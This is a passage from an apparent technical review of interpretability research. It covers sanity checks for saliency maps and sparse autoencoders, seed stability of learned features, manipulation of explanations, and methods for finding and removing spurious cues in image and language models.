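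The test was easier than using the whole dictionary would be. Its 30 features came from the 60 with the best automated scores. The experts also did not have to judge borderline cases, because they followed the procedure of the automated test, in which the feature was among the 20 strongest in activating passages and completely inactive in the others. With 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. Bouchacourt and Brison work for Doctolib, a health technology company, and the clinicians they thank for reviewing the descriptions also work with it.

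The study included no low-scoring features, so it can't show whether the automated score separates good descriptions from bad ones. It does show that human readers can find a group of high-scoring descriptions accurate, which the GPT-2 XL results had put in doubt. The two studies differ in many ways. For example, this one used directions instead of single units, and whole passages instead of individual words.

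The automated results for a wider selection of features were more modest. On text from the training collection, a language model's predictions based on the descriptions correlated at 0.44 with the right answers. On five other medical collections, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. Bouchacourt and Brison also tried a much simpler description, a list of words that were unusually frequent in the passages and questions that activated the feature. For the feature described as "bone", the list included "osteomyelitis" and "bone grafts". These word lists did about as well as the language model's descriptions, with a correlation of 0.44 on the training collection and between 0.24 and 0.31 on the others.

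## Whether the discovered concepts belong to the network

K-means will divide even random points into 25 clusters if an analyst asks for 25. A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary of features for any activations, and a language model will describe almost any feature in it. A list of well-named concepts is therefore weak evidence about the network. The patterns may come from the images or texts, from the algorithm, or from the reader's tendency to see meaning in a group of examples.

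Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field has relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. They recommend stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and working out whether a result comes from the method or from the network being studied. One of their examples of a weak hypothesis is that a network will contain units selective for some feature. Finding such units doesn't show whether the network needs them, or how many would occur by chance. A stronger hypothesis is that removing units selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. It also includes the rival prediction that, if the network spreads the feature over many units, removing the combined direction should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

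In earlier work, the same researchers trained networks with a penalty on units that responded differently to different classes. The networks still largely worked without such units, and some performed better. Units that are easy to interpret can therefore be unnecessary.

One weak claim of this kind is that there is a cluster of horse heatmaps with heat in one corner. The prediction that removing the copyright tag would affect the classifier was much stronger, because it could have been wrong. But nobody is likely to run such an experiment for each of 20,000 directions, so researchers have looked for ways to test a whole method at once, such as replacing part of the procedure with random numbers, repeating the whole procedure, or trying to manipulate the result.

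### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

The randomisation tests began with heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when the learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

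Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same heatmaps no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a neural network.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. But the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer resembled the original, and the rank correlation between the new and original heatmaps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the pixel values. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the background pixels are zero,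 so their scores are zero too, and the heatmap has the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned.

This matters for SpRAy because clusters of relevance maps could partly reflect the outlines in the photographs. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that the ε-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same map as gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different rule for their deep network, and the horse photographs themselves had not split into groups as the Fisher vector heatmaps did.

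*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images. When a picture contains one object, a method that always highlights objects looks right for any network. The researchers made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is uninformative on every task. The test can't establish accuracy either, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph.

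### Features of an untrained language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
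- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which a language model first represents each token;
- the model as its developers had saved it before any training;
- a control that used the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the model could not even tell which word it had received.

The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of each version, sampled 100 features per autoencoder, and had a language model describe the features. They scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

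A random network can have interpretable features because it preserves the structure of its input. Suppose each input is a weighted sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most of the strengths in $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so a feature that was active only for "Paris" can still be active only for "Paris". Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with nonlinear layers may make such structure more pronounced. They did not establish which effect explains the results on language models.

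They did find one measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$, and then the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random models, it was lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, because the control's features were meaningless but had high entropy throughout.

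An autoencoder that finds a "Paris" feature in a random network has correctly described something the network carries forward from its input, but the feature's high score is not evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. Their warning may also apply less to other kinds of data. They cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork is a relation between several pieces, so an untrained network cannot simply pass it on from a single token.

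ACE probably needs the same check. A random convolutional network should still produce similar activations for similar patches of blue, so K-means might well group patches of sky into a coherent cluster.

### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose correct features they knew. Each activation had 100 values and was a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The autoencoders also had 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the way the data was generated.

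The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They also measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%.

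The recovered features were almost all common. The most frequent features in this experiment occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so missing a rare feature hardly affected the reconstruction error. The frequencies the researchers chose imply that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences. That makes the gap between 71% and 9% less surprising, but missing the rare features still matters because they are a main reason for building large dictionaries.

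Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3 of the 3,200.

No one knows the correct features of a real language model, so for the second experiment Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines, each with a randomly initialised part that training could not change or could change only within limits.

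1. With fixed directions, the decoder's concept directions stay random. Training can only adjust when each one is active and how strongly.
2. With nearly fixed directions, each direction may turn during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
3. With a fixed encoder, random weights determine which inputs excite each feature. Training adjusts the threshold for activation and the directions.

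They compared these baselines with ordinary autoencoders in four ways. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, and interpretability by a detection score based on a language model's descriptions. The probing test checked whether the most relevant feature could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The causal editing test replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris.

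The table shows results for one autoencoder design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, averaged over three training runs.

| Measure | Fully trained | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed directions | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

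For interpretability, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one with nearly fixed directions scored 0.88 (the abstract gives 0.87). Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders combines the best results of different baselines. The probing figure comes from the baseline with fixed directions, which did much worse in causal editing, and the editing figure comes from the one with nearly fixed directions. Across two language models, three layers and two autoencoder designs, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, significantly better probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

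The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In this layer, which has 2,304 units, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore align the nearly fixed directions with features much more closely than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but this leaves out partial alignment. Fixed directions are a stricter baseline, though the encoder can still learn to detect a concept.

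The causal editing score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At the layer tested in Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. At that layer, the score could hardly have shown a large difference between any two dictionaries.

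The experiments give good reason to distrust these scores when they come without a baseline. They don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of current evaluation, not a rejection of autoencoders. They also consider the objection that groups of features might represent a concept together even if single features do not. When they allowed five features per concept in probing, the trained autoencoders led the best baseline by 3 to 8%. The researchers consider this advantage small and point out that people name and manipulate features one at a time.

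### Scores that do separate trained from untrained

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues reported two scores that passed a randomisation test. They studied autoencoders for the image networks CLIP and DINOv2, using photographs that people had already labelled with bird attributes or the objects present.

The first score measures how well small groups of features match each label. Suppose 10 of 100 birds have a striped belly, and one feature is active for 6 of these and no others. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, so its F1 score is 0.75. If a second feature is active for 3 more of the striped birds and no others, the pair covers 9 of the 10 and scores 0.95. A search adds features one at a time, up to three in the main experiments, and stops when the F1 score no longer improves.

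A feature can match a label merely because the two tend to occur together. The second score therefore tests what happens when only one attribute changes. With an image generator, the researchers edited photographs so that a solid breast became spotted, for example, while the bird, its pose and the background stayed the same. They checked the results by hand. For each pair, they recorded whether the features for the new attribute switched on and those for the old one switched off:

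$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average change over all pairs. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of the pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 30%, with no changes in the other direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations, the matching scores fell clearly and the perturbation score dropped to near zero. Existing measures were less reliable. One hardly distinguished the three conditions, another did not distinguish them on the bird photographs, and the untrained autoencoder scored higher on a third than the trained ones did.

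This result doesn't contradict the one on language models. An entirely untrained autoencoder is easier to beat than the partly trained baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, which Klotz and colleagues did not include. The image networks were also trained in every condition, so the experiment doesn't test whether the scores could identify features that come from a random network. The largest dictionary in the experiment had 4,096 directions, compared with 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B.

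The better test requires people to label the concepts beforehand, which concept discovery was meant to avoid, and it can't assess features that have no label. Still, its results are useful for choosing a dictionary. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better until they became very large, but the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary gives the search more chances to find a coincidental match.

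### Training the autoencoder again

An autoencoder starts with random weights, so two training runs can end with different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The problem appeared in three language models and with several autoencoder designs. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than older ReLU ones with a sparsity penalty, even at equal sparsity.

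Thirty percent is still far above chance, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never coincide. But the result shows that one run does not give the complete list of features a model uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one way of dividing up activation space that is useful in practice.

Some of the disagreement between runs may come only from the choice of directions. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle, with activations spread evenly in all directions within a plane. One run might cover the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both sets can rebuild any activation in the plane with non-negative strengths. But every direction is at least 60° from those in the other dictionary, so a comparison of single features would find no match.

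Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. Removing the unstable ones, most of which responded to rare surface details of the text, had little effect. In an artificial example with known features, separate runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different directions. This supports methods such as MCD that treat a concept as a subspace, although people found MCD's concepts hard to read.

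Similar overall performance does not show that two dictionaries agree, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes. Before relying on a particular feature, an analyst should check whether it reappears in other runs.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025), by Fel, Lubana and colleagues, proposes a repair for image networks. It requires every concept direction to be a weighted average of real activations $a_i$:

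$$v_j = \sum_i w_{ji} a_i, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1$$

This rule reduces the number of dictionaries that training can produce. In the earlier example of three activations that two dictionaries rebuild equally well, it excludes the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), because no average of the activations contains a zero, but allows (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3). A relaxed version allows small departures from the rule. In the researchers' examples, it separated a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws more finely than an ordinary TopK autoencoder did.

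The constraint can't show that the second pair is the right one, since the network might have computed its activations from (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Stability is also easy to achieve by other means. In an earlier comparison of factorisation methods by Fel and colleagues, K-means was the most stable but had the largest reconstruction error. A program that returned the same directions for every network would be perfectly stable, but its output would contain no information about any of them.

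### Changing the explanation on purpose

A manipulation test checks whether someone can change an explanation while the network and its answers stay the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) did this with heatmaps in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, two years before Ghorbani's paper on ACE. They changed a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and the heatmap became very different although the predicted class stayed the same.

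The heatmap may still have been accurate, because a network's gradient can change sharply between two almost identical images, and an accurate gradient map would change with it. But someone who reads the map as an explanation of why the network recognised the object would get two different explanations for the same answer. Methods that cluster heatmaps have the same problem.

Concept vectors are also vulnerable because they depend on a separate set of example pictures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* describes how carefully chosen changes to those pictures can reverse the result of TCAV. The changes could make polka dots appear important for recognising zebras, or stripes appear unimportant. The researchers also manipulated a method that generates images to illustrate what a unit responds to. The network stayed the same in these attacks, so the false explanation came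 entirely from the examples. ACE cuts its examples out of photographs of the class, so an attacker would probably have to alter those photographs.

Sparse autoencoders seem to be vulnerable too. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li, Srinivas and colleagues on adversarial changes to the input as evidence that the autoencoders' features are not very robust to perturbation.

An attack shows that an explanation can go wrong, but not how often it does in normal use. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and measured how often features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. In one set of autoencoders for GPT-2, common features nearly always stayed active. Rare features, active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, did so much less often.

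In these TopK autoencoders, increasing $k$, the number of features kept for each activation, from 32 to 128 lowered the average survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%. Quadrupling the dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so judging the autoencoders by reconstruction alone would favor a setting that made rare features less dependable.

The researchers traced the losses to the cutoff. If the last feature kept scores 5.01 and the first one rejected scores 5.00, a slight change in wording can reverse their order. In one GPT-2 layer, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. A new training term that favors stable feature rankings raised the survival rate of rare features on new texts by 8.8 percentage points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that not every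 feature should survive paraphrasing, because some represent the wording itself.

### The examples behind a concept

The choice of images or texts can change an explanation even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* found this repeatedly for methods in which people supply labelled examples, often called a probe dataset. Any difference between these examples and the random pictures can influence a concept vector. If most of the striped examples are animals outdoors and the random pictures show rooms, the vector for "striped" may partly mean "outdoors". Another analyst who used pictures of striped shirts would get a different vector from the same layer.

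With automatic discovery, researchers no longer choose examples for each concept, but they still choose the collection to search. ACE can only find concepts that appear in its 50 photographs of a class. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the scores for feature descriptions varied between collections of text.

The artificial experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that the collection also affects which features an autoencoder learns. Most of the designs recovered only the most common features, and how common a feature is depends on the data. An autoencoder trained on general web text might therefore miss a distinction between two medicines that the language model makes reliably, while one trained on medical records might find it. An analyst can repeat the discovery with a second collection and see which concepts reappear. A concept found with only one collection may still be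 real, because its absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that the network doesn't use it.

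## Whether automated explanations help people find and repair faults

Automated explanations are meant to reveal faults nobody suspected so that developers can repair the network. The padding strips found in the aeroplane pictures are an example of the first step. But researchers can't report the faults they miss, so published cases don't show how often a method succeeds. A better test gives users networks with faults known only to the researchers.

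### Searching for an unknown cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To create such networks, they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

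Before explaining a network, the researchers checked whether it had learned the cue. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer changed to the cue's class. They classed a network as spurious if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

The researchers tried four kinds of heatmap, TCAV, and a ranking of the training images by their influence on a prediction. None of these methods discovers concepts automatically. TCAV scores concepts automatically, but people supplied them. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones.

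The similarity score used to compare heatmaps is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives its range across the four heatmap methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map showing only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps of an image without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
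| Spurious and normal networks' maps of an image with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps mostly highlighted the tag when the image had one, but hardly ever the blur. The third row shows a risk of false alarms. The normal network did not rely on the tag, yet its heatmaps partly highlighted it and looked moderately similar to those of the spurious network.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that heatmaps of clean images don't help people detect the fault, but the evidence is less clear than they suggest. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ. But an engineer with a single network has nothing to compare it with, and the maps of two sound networks might differ just as much.

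TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only the joints and bones, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. The ranking of training images was also limited, because the analyst had to start from a tagged image to bring up others, which requires already suspecting the tag.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants about possible false cues. The median ratings were as follows.

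| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Spurious network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Uninformed participants who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people without an explanation, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. The explanations seem to have raised doubts without giving people enough reason to reject the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, another 2022 paper, disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

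### Whether an automated search would have found the cues

Adebayo and colleagues tested automated discovery only in an appendix, and only its first step. They ran ACE's segmentation algorithms on the altered images and checked whether the cue ended up in a segment of its own. The algorithms isolated the tag in 25% of the images and never worked well for the stripes or the blur.

ACE may miss the tag if only a quarter of the images yield a clean segment of it. In a sample of 50 images, that would be about 13. If each yielded a clean segment at all three resolutions, the cluster would have 39 segments. ACE requires more than 50 when a cluster comes from between a quarter and half of the images, so it would discard the cluster before anyone saw it. ACE might still keep the tag if the cluster also included segments that mix the tag with some background, but the researchers did not run the clustering.

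This test leaves out one advantage of automated discovery. The measure for unknown cues assumes that the analyst sees only images without the cue, but SpRAy and ACE usually search the training images, some of which must contain the cue for the network to have learned it. An engineer who receives a network without its training data does not have this advantage.

The blur is a harder problem because no segment or region contains it. Real networks use cues of this sort. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detection network that relied on which scanner took the X-ray, a difference that a person looking at clusters of image pieces could easily miss.

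### Faults in models trained without labels

Many developers now build classifiers on top of a foundation model, a large network already trained to turn images into vectors. A false cue in the foundation model can pass to every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues in models trained without class labels.

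BiLRP explains why a model treats two images as similar. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th entry of an image's vector, the similarity of two images is $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each entry among the regions of its image. It then scores every pair of regions, one from each image, by multiplying their shares. Suppose an entry is 3 in one image and 2 in the other, so it adds 6 to the similarity. If a caption contributes 2 of the 3 in the first image and all of the 2 in the second, the pair of captions gets 2 × 2 = 4 of the 6.

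One test case was a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, built on the medical model PubMedCLIP. The X-rays came from two collections, only one of which had COVID cases. Although the classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6%, it wrongly reported COVID in 40% of the COVID-negative images from the mixed collection. It classified every image from the other collection correctly. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID images to written annotations on the X-rays.

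The 40% error rate comes from ten errors on only 25 COVID-free test images from the mixed collection, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 60%. The researchers' main results also don't include a test with the writing removed from the X-rays. They could have noticed the uneven accuracy without any explanation method, by comparing the two collections. BiLRP added a possible reason for the unevenness, without using information about where the images came from.

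The evidence is stronger for CLIP, the general-purpose model that PubMedCLIP is based on. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, a cue that SpRAy had already exposed in another network. When Kauffmann and colleagues pasted the logo onto every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of classifiers built on two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, hardly changed. However, these two models represented fish pictures by the people holding the fish. The accuracy of their fish classifiers fell by 3.6 and 7.5 percentage points on pictures with people in them, with the classes rebalanced.

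The third case was a program that inspects factory products and flags an image as defective if it differs too much from all the images of intact products. Heatmaps showed that most of the score came from the actual defects, but some came from the background. The researchers then split the explanation by level of detail, from broad shapes to fine grain, and found that the background's contribution came mostly from the fine grain. This suggested that smoother images would cause problems. When they switched to a better resizing program that smooths edges, the inspection program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the image quality had improved.

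In all three cases, a person read the explanations and worked out the fault. The algorithms did not group or rank anything. The work therefore supports the claim that explanations can expose unexpected faults, but it is weaker evidence that the search for faults can be automated.

### Searching the units of a network

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated more of the search in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. For every unit in a layer, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part, and converts the crops to vectors with a CLIP-type model. It then averages these vectors to represent the unit. CLIP-type models also convert text to vectors, so an analyst can type "watermark" and get the units whose vectors are closest to the word's vector.

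In an audit, the analyst lists valid and false cues for a class. The program scores every unit's similarity to both lists, after subtracting its similarity to an empty text, and calculates how much the unit contributes to the class. A person then inspects the units that match neither list. These units matter most for finding unknown faults, because they represent whatever cues the analyst did not anticipate.

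Dreyer and colleagues audited the class "ox" in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Among the units without a label, one responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks. All three appear with oxen in the training images, for example in pictures of farmers ploughing a field.

To test whether these cues affected the answer, the researchers generated pictures with the cues but no ox. When the generated pictures had a single cue, such as a palm tree or a cart, a real ox picture got a higher "ox" score than a generated one in more than 98% of random pairs. When they combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, that share fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. Each cue alone was therefore a minor fault, but the combination was a serious one, so an analyst who tested one concept at a time might have dismissed all three.

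The researchers also audited 26 other ImageNet classes and found that false or background cues, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver", contributed to all of them. These results are less certain, because a unit's match to a description does not show that the cue alone can change the network's answer.

SemanticLens also depends on the model that interprets the crops. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP gives extra weight to text and faces. If the CLIP-type model in SemanticLens does the same, SemanticLens may describe a unit by a caption or a face in the unit's example images when the unit responds to something else. Researchers can replace the CLIP-type model with a specialised one, as they did for medical images.

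### Modelling a cue and removing it

Once an analyst has found a false cue, the simplest repair is to delete the training images that contain it and retrain. This also discards the valid features in those images, which is a problem when data are scarce. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed two alternatives, which they call class artifact compensation, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the expanded version of their ImageNet study.

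Both begin in the same way:

1. SpRAy separates the images with the cue from those without it.
2. The computer records the activations of both groups at one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the groups. As in TCAV, this gives a direction $v$ of length one, which stands for the cue.

The projective version doesn't retrain the network. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces each activation $a$ with

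$$a' = a - \big(v^\top a - v^\top z\big)\,v,$$

where $z$ is the average activation of the images without the cue. This sets the amount of the cue in every image to the clean average. Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), an image with a watermark has the activation (5, 5), and the clean average along $v$ is 2. The image's value along $v$ is 3 + 4 = 7, so the step subtracts 5 times $v$. The result is (2, 1), whose value along $v$ is 2.

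The augmentative version instead adds the cue to randomly chosen images of all classes, either by pasting the watermark into the picture or by moving the activation along $v$. It then continues training the network. If the watermark appears equally often with every class, it no longer helps to predict any of them, so training should favor other features.

Anders and colleagues illustrated both versions with two groups of points to be separated by a straight line. A cue in one group tilted the line. Adding the cue to some points in the other group and retraining returned the line almost to its original position. Projection immediately removed the cue's effect on the line, but left the line slightly too close to one group unless they chose a different reference point. They also applied the methods to ImageNet and to collections of face and skin lesion images, and report that this considerably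 reduced the networks' reliance on false cues.

### Why removal can damage valid features

Projection assumes that the network represents every other concept at right angles to the cue, which the paper calls a "strong assumption". Clean images pass through almost unchanged if this holds, but otherwise projection weakens valid features too.

In the example, suppose that the second unit represents fur and that the class score equals this unit's activation. Before the repair, increasing the activation by 1 raises the score by 1. The direction for fur, (0, 1), overlaps with $v$, so projection changes this increase to (−0.48, 0.36), and the score rises by only 0.36. The repair has removed almost two thirds of the effect of a good feature.

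Like any concept vector, $v$ can also encode other differences between the two groups of images. If most of the watermarked pictures show trucks from the front, projecting out $v$ may remove part of the network's representation of truck fronts. Retraining is safer in this respect because the network can learn to compensate, but it takes more computation and needs access to training data.

Another approach is to penalise the network during training when its heatmaps highlight a forbidden region. Anders and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee a repair, because a network can produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. Training could therefore change the heatmap and leave the fault in place.

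### Repairs with results before and after

Dreyer and colleagues compared removal with retraining in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They first listed the signs that dermatologists look for, such as a ragged border, and false cues known from earlier studies, including rulers, plasters and reddish skin. SemanticLens found units for these false cues, which made it an efficient way to check for known problems, but it did not discover new ones. In the network, plasters and red skin counted strongly against melanoma, and a ruler counted slightly towards it.

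For the first repair, they switched off 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. For the second, they removed the affected training images, pasted artificial versions of the cues onto others at random, and retrained the network. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on images without the cues. For melanoma, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

Both repairs seemed to work when judged by accuracy on clean test images, but adding the cues to those images revealed a difference. Switching off the units helped only a little, and a red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20 percentage points. Information about redness was probably spread over more units than the 40 identified. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the cues.

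Kauffmann and colleagues had more success without retraining the foundation model. They repaired the shared model rather than each classifier, so that one repair could benefit every classifier built on it. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the channels that responded most to text. For the inspection programs, they blurred every image slightly before analysis to remove the fine grain.

| Model | Changed condition | Original images | Changed images, before repair | Changed images, after repair |
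|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks (accuracy) | Logo on every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| Distance-based inspection (F1) | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, a more advanced inspection program (F1) | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The repairs also maintained or improved performance on the original images. The better result may have come partly from removing a cue in an early layer, before later layers could combine it with other features.

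These tests cover only tasks for which text and fine detail were useless. A classifier that distinguishes delivery companies by the lettering on their vans could get worse if it used the repaired CLIP. Blurring could likewise hide a hairline crack that a classifier needs to detect. A repair to a shared model affects every classifier built on it, so it can help some and harm others.

### Whether explanations help people in practice

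In most controlled studies, people predict a network's answers rather than look for its faults. In the CRAFT study, for example, concept explanations helped people predict the network's answers for huskies and wolves but not for two species of fox. An explanation seems to help most when the network relies on something that people can see but would not have guessed. The study doesn't show whether participants would have recognised the network's reliance on such a cue as a fault.

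Research on heatmaps gives reason to be cautious about such gains. Adebayo and colleagues cite one study in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of a classifier but hardly helped them predict its answers on new images. In another, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. Concept explanations also consist largely of example images, so they too need to be more effective than this simpler alternative.

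User studies are also rare in machine learning research. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation methods from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% included a user study. Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, were the most common topic. These figures are approximate, because the language model agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked.

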